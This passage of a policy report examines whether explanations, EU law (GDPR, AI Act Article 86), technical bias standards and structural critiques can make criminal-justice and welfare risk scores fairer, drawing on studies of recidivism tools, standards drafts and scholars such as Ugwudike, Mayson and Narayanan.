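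However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with explanations, and random differences between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. In the first condition, each participant saw only two Black and two white candidates who had not reoffended. One wrong refusal therefore changed a group's false positive rate by 50 points. The last row below gives the average gap that would arise if participants refused half of the candidates at random, with no bias at all:

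| Gap in false positive rates | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By race, as measured | 40 points | 20 points | 17 points |
| By sex, as measured | 29 points | 23 points | 13 points |
| Expected by chance | 38 points | 27 points | 20 points |

The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter much. But chance could produce a decline about as large as the one they measured, so the experiment is weak evidence that the explanations made anyone fairer. The experiment also could not show whether people can use such charts to spot a biased recommendation, because the researchers generated the charts at random.

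The type of explanation appears to matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations listing the important predictors led people to rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations showing similar cases helped people follow good advice without making them less accurate when the advice was bad. The experiment measured accuracy, not fairness, but it gives courts some reason to prefer explanations that show similar cases.

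### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes how scholars have disagreed about whether the regulation grants a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

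In February 2025, the EU's highest court largely settled what companies must tell people about automated credit assessments. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, says the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

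A company cannot withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

Police and criminal courts follow separate data protection rules, not the GDPR, so a defendant cannot rely on this judgment directly. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, but the rule probably wouldn't cover a decision by a caseworker who gives a score little weight.

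The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 86, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system must provide it, so a welfare office could not refer the person to its software supplier instead. The act's list of high-risk uses includes welfare eligibility, credit scoring, hiring and some police assessments of reoffending.

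It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU amended the act to delay the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (amending regulation, EUR-Lex). Article 86 is not among the delayed provisions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) explains that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed, so an agency could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

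### Using an explanation to contest a score

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a problem that the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale identified in 2017: even an accurate account of what influenced a decision is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. A law that requires explanations cannot solve this problem by itself. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, makes a similar point in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) and asks for EU guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and redress.

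Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence of an error in the record. Suppose a 30-year-old has five recorded arrests, none for a misdemeanour. The scorecard above gives 2 points and a flag. If one of the arrests belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct total is 0 and the flag disappears. Anyone can check this by hand. With an opaque model, the person would need to see the data behind the score and rerun the model with the corrected figure. The Court of Justice has similarly suggested that companies explain how different data would have affected the result.

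A person can also show that equally good models give different answers. If 70 of 100 such models flag someone and 30 do not, at least 30 must be wrong about that person, whichever answer is correct. The agency then needs a reason to trust its own model over the others. A second readable model in Zeng and colleagues' paper provides an approximate example. It lists five predictors, but its weights amount to a single rule of flagging everyone with five or more prior arrests. Unlike the first card, it would not flag a 20-year-old with one prior arrest. Zeng and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as similar. An agency could reply that the first card is slightly better, since it flags 77 per cent of people who are rearrested and the second flags 71 per cent, with nearly the same false positive rate.

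Finally, a person can present relevant facts that the model ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts of the work. Such evidence is harder to find against a risk score, because nobody can prove that they will not commit a future crime. A defendant could point to a new job or a completed treatment programme, but the judge would have to decide how much that should lower the risk.

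A defendant who receives a perfect explanation of their score still cannot tell whether the tool wrongly flags Black people more often than white people. Checking this requires the scores and outcomes of many people, so explanations of individual scores cannot replace audits.

### Whether a readable tool can still be unjust

Ugwudike accepts that explainability techniques can address opacity, but considers them tech-reformist when they focus on an algorithm's technical performance. The paper's examples include Zeng and colleagues' scorecards and a predictive policing model that explains its forecasts by past events, weather and social and demographic data. Residents could learn from such an explanation that police expect crime on their street because they recorded crime there before, but not whether police had recorded more crime there only because they had patrolled it more.

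On this view, a tool can be fully explainable and still unjust. The full scorecard for PATTERN, the US federal prison tool, is public, yet the false positive rate of its general tool for men was more than twice as high for Black men as for white men. Zeng and colleagues' card has the same weakness as other tools trained on arrests, since three of its five lines count prior arrests and it was trained to predict another arrest.

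Ugwudike therefore endorses a broader kind of explanation, quoting the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas, who called in 2018 for "explanations of the process behind a model's development". For the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, Shapley values could have shown which facts raised a patient's predicted cost, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict. Requiring the makers to justify choosing cost over illness might have exposed the problem sooner. In Rotterdam, a record of the development process could have shown that nobody had run the script for checking bias.

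Developers write such disclosures themselves and may leave out decisions that reflect badly on them. The disclosures are also more useful to auditors and lawmakers than to a defendant with a hearing the next morning, who needs to know whether the arrest count is right.

The main defence of explainability rests on that need. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which examines the regulation of AI in the public sector, notes that design and policy frameworks treat explainability as a means to contestability, people's ability to challenge decisions. Contestability has value even if the wider system remains unfair. A defendant flagged because of someone else's arrest has a strong claim to have the mistake corrected now, and reforming policing would not make that claim less urgent.

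The defence is much weaker when the record is accurate but policing was unequal. Suppose two 30-year-olds have behaved in the same way, but one lives in a heavily policed area and has five arrests, while the other has three. Neither has been arrested for a misdemeanour. The scorecard flags only the first, who can see exactly why but has no error to correct. Freiesleben and colleagues' other grounds may not help either, because they deliberately take the organisation's own standards as given. If the agency has decided that arrests are an acceptable measure of risk, the defendant has to challenge that choice.

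An explanation can still help with that larger challenge. Because the scorecard shows that the two extra arrests made the whole difference, a defence lawyer could argue that the court should give the flag less weight. To win, the lawyer would also need evidence about how police patrol the two areas, which no explanation of the model contains.

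## Technical standards

Developers largely decide what to test for bias, what to record and what to tell buyers. Technical standards are meant to make those decisions more uniform. They are documents in which a recognised body sets common requirements or methods for a product or activity. Following a standard is usually voluntary, although a contract can make it compulsory and a law can reward it.

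A law binds everyone it covers. A guideline gives advice and usually sets no requirements that an inspector could check. A benchmark is a fixed test that scores each system but does not define what score is good enough.

The main standards on bias prescribe a process. Developers must document their data, test the tool on different groups and review the results. A tool with a large disparity between groups can meet such a standard if its developer has carried out and documented each step. A standard could instead prescribe an outcome, for example by limiting the difference in false positive rates between groups to 5 percentage points. The four-fifths rule comes closer to an outcome standard, but it is only a rule of thumb.

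### The main documents on bias

The international bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish standards for information technology. Their technical report TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use. CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) is the European edition. Technical reports provide information but set no requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), sets requirements for treating unwanted bias. It applies to systems that sort people into categories or predict a number, including those that produce risk scores. ISO/IEC began the work because no international standard set out the steps for treating such bias.

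The engineering association IEEE (2025) published the standard IEEE 7003 in January 2025. It covers how to choose the data for checking a model and how to stop users from misreading the output, for instance by mistaking a correlation for a cause. It also covers how developers should set and communicate the limits within which they have validated an algorithm. For example, a company that validated its tool only on adults should say so before a juvenile court buys it.

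The standard centres on a "bias profile". IEEE distinguishes productive bias, which guides a system's predictions, from harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality. For example, a recidivism tool has to treat people with long and short records differently, but it should not add to the effects of unequal policing. According to IEEE, the standard lets a system's creators "define, measure and communicate" how they use bias, and much therefore depends on how they distinguish productive from harmful bias.

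The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader view in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270; Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), which offered preliminary guidance rather than a standard. It identified three sources of harm: statistical errors, human judgement and the workings of institutions. FedScoop reported that experts thought the government needed more research on the human and social sources before it could set a standard.

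In its guidance, NIST considers the usual statistical definition of bias, systematic inaccuracy, too narrow to cover all the risks. A tool could count as unbiased under this definition while reproducing the label bias in arrest records.

### A recidivism tool under TS 12791

Suppose a company builds a tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested within two years and plans to sell it to county courts. The steps below follow the final draft of TS 12791, which national standards bodies voted on in the summer of 2024. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

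1. The company identifies the people whom bias in the tool could affect, and the "at-risk groups" among them. These can be combinations, such as young Black men. The draft does not list the groups, so the company chooses them, subject to any legal requirements. It could overlook parents, as Amsterdam did.
2. It documents and evaluates its data. Where appropriate, this includes considering the effects of a label that stands in for something nobody can observe, and the risk of feedback loops. The company would therefore have to consider the gap between arrest and offending, but it could still keep arrest as its label.
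3. Before testing the tool, it sets acceptance criteria, such as a maximum error rate, and justifies them. The company chooses the tolerance. It must also name the people involved in the decision, who then state whether they are satisfied with how the tool works. The draft does not specify what happens if they are not.
4. It records why it chose each input and, where it has identified a risk of bias, considers whether any input is a proxy for a demographic group. It does not have to remove the proxies it finds.
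5. It checks the training data for each at-risk group, for example to see whether one group has more missing records. If the data do not state people's race but the company can work it out from them, it must add race for use in these checks. The company chooses the measures of data quality and explains its choice.
6. It tests the model, and then the whole system, on data not used for training, and compares the results for different groups using "appropriate metrics". The company chooses the metrics, explains why, and decides whether any differences are acceptable under its own criteria.
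7. It plans how to check that its corrections keep working after the sale. The company decides what should trigger a new round of tests, such as a court in another county adopting the tool.

The choices in steps 3 and 6 can determine whether the tool passes. Suppose the tool performs like the one in the worked example on the impossibility results, with equal predictive values and false negative rates in two groups but false positive rates of 40 and 17 per cent.

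| Criterion the company sets in advance | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values differ by at most 5 points | No difference | Pass |
| False positive rates differ by at most 5 points | 23 points | Fail |
| False positive rates differ by at most 25 points | 23 points | Pass |
| No group's false positive rate exceeds 45 per cent | Highest is 40 per cent | Pass |

Under the draft, a company could use any of these criteria if it justified the choice. The draft's example is a maximum false positive or false negative rate, as in the last row, not a maximum gap between groups.

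Even if the tool passes, the company must tell the relevant stakeholders if it gives correct results more often for one group than for another, and explain why. Here the tool is correct for 60 per cent of people in the first group and 76 per cent in the second. But the company may have some say over who counts as relevant, and it could tell the courts without telling defendants.

The company must also consider adjusting biased training data, though it can choose the technique. The draft's suggestions include resampling, adversarial training and separate classifiers for different groups. A version of the separate-classifier approach changed almost no predictions at the Ontario college. The draft's advice that raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome could mislead a careless reader. This is true when a court detains people who score above the threshold, but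 when a bank lends to people who score above it, raising it means fewer people get loans.

### Standards under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, following a standard can bring a legal advantage. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the developers, to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 also sets quality criteria for training and test data, but it does not name a fairness measure or a maximum disparity. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the act follows the method of product safety law, in which standards supply the technical detail.

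According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. Its experts come from industry, academia and wider society and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

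A developer who follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity: authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. A developer can ignore the standard but then has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

International standards do not automatically have this effect. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, did not match the act's rules on quality management, so it requested a new standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, as a European document in 2024, but its Estonian catalogue entry does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

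### The bias standard and the deadlines in late 2026

The Official Journal cited the first standard supporting the AI Act, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so developers cannot yet use it to claim a presumption of conformity. Work on it began in August 2024, according to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for public comment in October 2026.

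Late standards are one reason the EU postponed the act's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

| Systems covered | Main rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as deciding welfare eligibility | 2 December 2027 |
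| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The bias standard may be ready only about two months before the rules apply to developers of welfare and justice tools. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the quality management draft for comment in late October 2025, and the Official Journal cited the finished standard about a year later. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready around October 2027.

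The rules will apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed, so a welfare office that starts using a tool in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the rules on bias apply.

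The same regulation removes one obstacle to testing. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health, which developers may need in order to compare groups. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such information to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They may use such data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

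They must also keep other parties from accessing the data, which protects the people concerned but may prevent an outside auditor from checking the results. The extended permission allows a welfare office, for example, to test its tool by ethnicity, but does not require it to.

### Who writes the standards

Critics object that private committees are deciding questions of values. The published scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18283, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a company's specification calls for equal predictive values, unequal false positive rates may not count as unwanted. The word "includes" means the scope could also cover biases that other people object to, and the scope refers to the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights. Even so,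 Napolitano has good reason to worry that companies will keep considerable power over what counts as fair.

The final text could reduce that power by fixing a measure and a tolerance, but the committee would then be making the value judgement. A better division of labour would have legislators or regulators decide which errors matter most in a given use and how large a gap is acceptable, and standards bodies specify how to measure that gap.

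The presumption of conformity is also limited to the requirements of the legislation behind the standard, so it does not settle whether a system breaks equality law. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found, without needing a technical standard on AI, that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way.

Another objection is that industry has too much influence over drafting. The bias standard took over two years to reach public comment, and a large company can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for that long than a group representing welfare recipients can. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 to discuss the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how these standards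 are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

There are efforts to widen participation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has helped to draft one of the AI Act standards, and its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) aims to bring in more participants. An EU-supported programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on information technology standards in general. That averages less than €8,000 each, which may cover travel and some working time but would not cover years of following a committee.

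CEN and CENELEC's decision to speed up standards development could make public comments less useful. Normally a draft goes to a formal vote after public consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that gets a positive response can skip that vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for the bias standard, a civil rights group could make a valid objection and still see the first version published unchanged.

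### Who can read them

A person flagged by a tool may have to pay to read the standard that the tool's developer claims to follow. ISO/IEC charges 135 Swiss francs for TS 12791, while the Estonian standards body sells the European edition for €24.40. TS 12791 also relies on three other standards for some of its requirements. These costs are small for a company but can deter a defendant or a volunteer group. IEEE 7003 is free, so standards do not have to be sold.

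EU law is moving towards open access, at least for the harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), a case about toy safety, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

### Whether compliance changes results

Supporters can reply that even a process standard gives buyers and courts a minimum to enforce. A county can write TS 12791 into a contract, which would require the company to disclose features of the tool that could affect bias, such as unrepresentative data, and justify anything it withheld. If the company claimed to follow the standard but had never compared results across groups, a court could find that the claim was false. Shared definitions would also help, since auditors in New York could not agree on which groups to use as a comparison.

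Some failures in the earlier cases would have breached the draft's requirements. The draft requires tests for each at-risk group, but Rotterdam never ran its script for checking bias. It also requires representative training data unless the method is designed to work without them, and Amsterdam's records were not representative of ordinary applicants. The draft would have directed the makers of the hospital algorithm to consider what might go wrong with using cost as a stand-in for illness.

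But these duties might not have changed the outcome. The hospital tool's makers could have considered the problem and still kept cost as the label. Amsterdam tested its model by nationality and corrected it, but the correction failed in the pilot.

The published case for these standards includes no evidence that adopting one has reduced a measured disparity. The draft of TS 12791 lists techniques without reporting how far any of them narrowed a gap between groups, and the European bias standard is not yet finished. A useful test would measure group error rates in tools before and after their developers adopted a standard, and compare the change with that in similar tools whose developers did not adopt one. Until such results exist, a court that buys a compliant tool still needs to see its error rates for each group.

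## The argument that the sources of disparity lie outside the algorithm

Ugwudike argues that bias begins outside the algorithm, so work on the algorithm alone can treat only the symptoms. Better methods could fix some of the weaknesses in debiasing, audits, explanations and standards, but this objection would apply even if all four worked as intended.

### The case in five steps

Ugwudike does not set the argument out step by step, but it comes down to these claims:

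1. The data record unequal treatment and unequal conditions as well as people's behaviour.
2. Technical remedies act only on the algorithm.
3. The source of the disparity therefore remains, and it will bias the next tool too.
4. The power to choose the data, the label and the measure of fairness stays with the same people.
5. Technical repair makes a tool look neutral, which lends authority to everything the repair left unchanged.

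Two of Ugwudike's concepts support the last two claims. "Digital capital", a term from digital sociology, means the knowledge, skills and money that people need to create a technology and benefit from it, which software companies and justice agencies have but most of the people they score lack. Ugwudike uses "digital racialisation of risk" to describe how inflated scores for Black people strengthen the old belief that race and crime are linked, exposing Black people to more profiling and punishment.

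Ugwudike draws on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wrote in 2019 that criminal justice data come from "histories of exclusion and discrimination". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the technology scholar Ben Green have argued in more depth that fairness measures examine a single decision and leave out the social structures around it. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university that equalises its offers across groups, and might treat this as a substitute for the harder work of improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

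The conclusion is milder than the phrase "only the symptoms" suggests. Ugwudike calls bias "partly" structural and accepts technical remedies that take structural sources into account. The first three claims show at most that technical remedies are not enough, and only the fifth gives a reason to think they do harm.

### Unequal treatment and unequal conditions

The first claim combines two explanations that the legal scholar Mayson separates in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). Police may arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, or the groups may commit a given crime at different rates. By Mayson's calculation, the US arrest rate in 2017 was at least twice as high for Black people as for white people in every category except drink-driving, drunkenness and breaches of liquor laws. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. We cannot tell from arrest figures alone how much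 of each gap comes from policing.

Structural causes can lie behind both misleading arrest data and real differences in offending. Mayson attributes differences in crimes of poverty to segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity, and holds that white men commit more high-stakes financial crime because they control high finance. If arrests misrepresent offending, a better label could in principle remove the error, but if the label is accurate and the rates differ, developers can only exchange one disparity for another.

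Mayson illustrates the harm such an exchange can do with a study of juvenile records by the statistician Richard Berk. Berk adjusted the data so that the model would predict arrests for violence equally often for Black and white juveniles. The model then missed 98 per cent of violent-crime arrests among Black juveniles and 92 per cent among white juveniles. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, and the base rate of these arrests was higher among Black juveniles, so more of the missed crimes would have had Black victims.

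### Dividing a score gap into four parts

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, offer a way to separate what a tool's designers add to a disparity from what they find in the world. They write the gap between two groups' average scores as a sum:

gap = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

D is the difference between the two groups' averages, f is the true outcome, and g is the outcome the designer chooses to predict. Here, h is the ideal prediction of g from the chosen inputs, and t is the trained model's prediction. The three brackets therefore measure the effects of choosing the outcome, choosing the inputs and training the model. Kleinberg and colleagues call the remaining term, D(f), structural disadvantage.

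The examples used to support this argument come mostly from hiring. A police force that ranks recruits by how many arrests they are likely to make will hire different people from one that looks for rapport with residents. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges but not of the two-year colleges that more Black students attend. A manager who feels threatened by capable women might hire only women who interview badly, and a model trained on the people hired would then underrate women in general.

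The formula works for risk scores as well. In this invented example, police catch 75 per cent of the people who reoffend in group A and 50 per cent in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reoffending rate | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 4 (structural disadvantage) |
| Rearrest rate | 30% | 18% | 12 points | +8 (choice of outcome) |
| Ideal prediction from the chosen inputs | 29% | 19% | 10 points | −2 (choice of inputs) |
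| Average score | 30% | 17% | 13 points | +3 (training) |

Ugwudike's first claim holds here, because 4 of the 13 points in the gap exist before anyone designs a tool. But designers are responsible for the other 9 and could in principle remove them. Fixing one part alone can widen the total gap, as better inputs would here, from 13 to 15 points, unless the designers also changed the outcome or the training.

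The formula holds for any numbers, so it cannot show how large each part is. The paper itself says that designers have no access to f. A court in this example could measure the 12-point gap in rearrest and the 13-point gap in scores, but without a record of undetected crime it could not tell that only 4 of the 12 points reflected behaviour. Calling the remainder "structural disadvantage" is also overconfident. If one group is younger on average, part of its higher reoffending rate may reflect age.

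### Whether the source remains

Unequal policing is a structural source of disparity, but it appears in the formula under the choice of outcome. A designer can therefore keep a source of disparity out of the score even when it lies outside the algorithm. The makers of the hospital algorithm did this when they stopped relying on cost alone, although Black patients' access to care remained as unequal as before. Ugwudike could fairly reply that this repair succeeded because the researchers understood the inequality, which suggests that a structural diagnosis can lead to a technical remedy.

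Risk scores can also contribute to the conditions that later tools record. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) cites research showing that pretrial detention makes people more likely to be convicted and to reoffend, and less likely to find work. If a corrected tool leads judges to detain fewer low-risk people, it may slightly reduce future arrests and unemployment. The claim that technical remedies do not affect the sources of disparity is therefore too strong, though a better score will do little about segregation or poor schools.

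Successful repairs of discriminatory algorithms seem to be uncommon. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) finds only a few cases in which a discriminatory algorithm was the main problem and its owner was willing to act. Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements, Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, and a British police force changed a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure. In most other cases the main problem was a failing institution, the lack of a way to appeal or a political dispute about who should get what.

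### Whether equalised odds is any less technical

Ugwudike applies the contrast between technical and structural aims to the COMPAS dispute. On this account, the tool's maker defined fairness technically when it appealed to predictive parity. Ugwudike attributes a different measure, equalised odds, to ProPublica and sees it as serving the broader structural aim.

Mayson lists the two measures together as measures of equal output, and evaluators calculate both from the same confusion matrix, so they do not separate in this way. Both also count a new arrest as a new crime, which is why Johndrow and Lum rejected them.

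Nor does equalised odds necessarily help Black defendants. Ugwudike quotes Humerick's estimate that it could have moved 384 of them, about 10 per cent of the Black defendants in the sample, to a lower rating. ProPublica's counts give the same figure if the false positive rate for Black defendants falls to the white rate. But there is more than one way to equalise the rates:

| | Wrong flags | Correct flags |
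|---|---|---|
| Give Black defendants the white error rates | 384 fewer, all on Black defendants | 375 fewer, all on Black defendants |
| Give white defendants the Black error rates | 318 more, all on white defendants | 191 more, all on white defendants |

Both rows satisfy equalised odds, but in the second no Black defendant is better off. Preferring the first row means judging how many wrong flags are tolerable and how many missed cases are worth accepting to avoid them. Ugwudike has good reason to care about who bears the burden of false positives, but equalised odds cannot justify that concern.

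### Who makes the choices

Such judgements lead to Ugwudike's argument about digital capital, which is that without legislation, the makers and buyers of a tool decide what counts as fair and the people it scores have no say. Earlier cases support this. The final draft of the international bias standard let a company set its own tolerance for error. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check even though a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed it.

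Narayanan describes a similar shift in medicine. When organ transplant services began allocating organs by algorithm, aims such as saving the most lives became more important relative to other ideas of who deserves an organ, apparently with little public awareness or debate.

Spreading digital capital more widely would change who makes decisions about these tools, but those people would still have to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another. For a pilot project in Philadelphia, local stakeholders judged that failing to predict an arrest for domestic violence was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one, according to Mayson. The developers therefore built the model to accept ten false positives for each false negative. Such a tool affects both defendants and victims, but defendants might well have chosen a lower ratio and victims a higher one.

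Abebe and colleagues see an opportunity in the explicit choices that an algorithm requires. A judge can weigh risk for years without saying how, but a developer has to specify the outcome, the inputs and the point at which risk becomes high, and the public can dispute each of these choices. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may still make them in private, and may prefer whatever is easy to measure.

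Officials may also not be able to state their values in advance. Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators find out what they value by comparing particular policies. If so, a city council asked to choose an acceptable false positive rate in the abstract may choose poorly. Showing it how two versions of a tool would affect actual applicants would probably work better.

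### Whether people would decide more fairly

Critics of algorithms have to say what should replace them, and the usual alternative is a judge or caseworker. Mayson argues that this alternative has the same problem, because every prediction uses the past as a guide to the future. A judge's predictions also reflect past inequality, only less precisely than an algorithm's, so rejecting the algorithm leaves the inequality in place and makes it harder to see.

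Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that discrimination is easier to prove in an algorithm than in a human decision-maker. Investigators can change one fact about an applicant and rerun the model to see whether the score moves, or retrain it on the same data to check whether the developer built it properly. They cannot do this with a manager, who may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. In one hiring experiment that the paper cites, employers called back 34 per cent of white applicants and 14 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants.

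The same paper describes a simulation that compared New York City judges' bail decisions with a rule that detained only the defendants an algorithm rated most likely to miss court. The rule would have cut the jail population by 42 per cent without increasing missed appearances. About 50,000 people spend time in the city's jails each year, so that would mean roughly 20,000 fewer. Black and Hispanic people accounted for nearly 90 per cent of those jailed, so they would have benefited most. Predicting missed appearances rather than arrests also avoids much of the label bias in arrest data.

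The simulation assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but judges in Kentucky did not all respond to risk scores in the same way. Mayson and Narayanan both cite research by the economist Megan Stevenson, who found that the state's pretrial risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in rural, mostly white counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. The disparity came from how judges used the scores, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed it.

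The claim that people carry the *same* bias as algorithms is also too simple. Amsterdam's caseworkers and its first model were biased against different groups. Some people also have relevant knowledge that a model lacks. As a public defender in New Orleans, Mayson learned that three past arrests suggested serious trouble in a white man but meant little for a Black man, because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time. Mayson uses this to argue for giving algorithms access to race. It shows equally well that an informed judge could correct a mistake that a race-blind score would repeat, though it does not show how many judges reason this way.

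### Formal work as a way to expose injustice

Abebe and colleagues accept much of the structural criticism and reject the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself. They nevertheless identify four ways in which computing research can support wider reform, each with a risk:

| Role | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: measuring a problem | Tests showing that facial analysis works worse for women and people with darker skin | People aim for the measure and forget its purpose, as some employers do with the four-fifths rule |
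| Formalisation: making a goal exact | Two reasonable aims for household subsidies, which can rank families in opposite orders | Developers leave out values that are hard to quantify |
| Rebuttal: showing what technology cannot do | Proofs that no score can satisfy every measure of fairness | Critics prompt a better tool where none may be needed |
| Synecdoche: using a part to draw attention to the whole | Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a book about poverty told through welfare algorithms | Attention stays on the technology |

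The impossibility results are most important to this argument as a rebuttal. They apply to judges as well as algorithms, so they provide one of the strongest arguments for looking beyond the algorithm, even though they come from formal research that structural critics often consider too narrow.

### Whether technical repair lends authority and distracts

Movva argues that arrest records describe what police did, but researchers working on fair pretrial tools often treat them as facts about defendants. Calling the resulting tools fair then gives the records unwarranted technical legitimacy. Movva cites a precedent from the 1990s, when US police used crime statistics to justify racial profiling. This led to more arrests of Black and Latino people, which officials then took as evidence that these communities needed still more policing.

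Complaints about a biased risk score could also become a distraction if they lead an agency to buy a less biased one and stop there. Abebe and colleagues cite the sociologist Kevin Haggerty on a similar problem in the campaign against surveillance cameras. Opponents argued that the cameras did not work, which left them with little to say against cameras that did.

Evidence for either claim is thin. Narayanan, who is sympathetic, says that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements delay deeper reform, but that this is "hard to test empirically". The best evidence is that makers of hiring software have advertised their bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video interview tool, adding glasses or a bookshelf to the same recording raised the score considerably.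 This suggests that companies use fairness work to protect their reputations, but it doesn't show that any employer or legislature gave up a larger reform as a result.

Correll and colleagues found that extra detail made people trust a discriminatory model more. This makes the claim about authority more plausible, but their experiment did not examine support for reform.

In other cases, work on algorithms did not prevent broader action. After the tests of facial analysis, Microsoft and IBM reported better accuracy for the groups affected, but further research and campaigning led several US cities to ban police use of facial recognition. In Los Angeles, a system for allocating scarce housing to homeless people informed a strategy report in 2016, and the city then increased funding for low-income housing. By 2018, despite the work on fairness, more than 100 civil rights and community organisations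 had raised more basic concerns about pretrial risk assessment.

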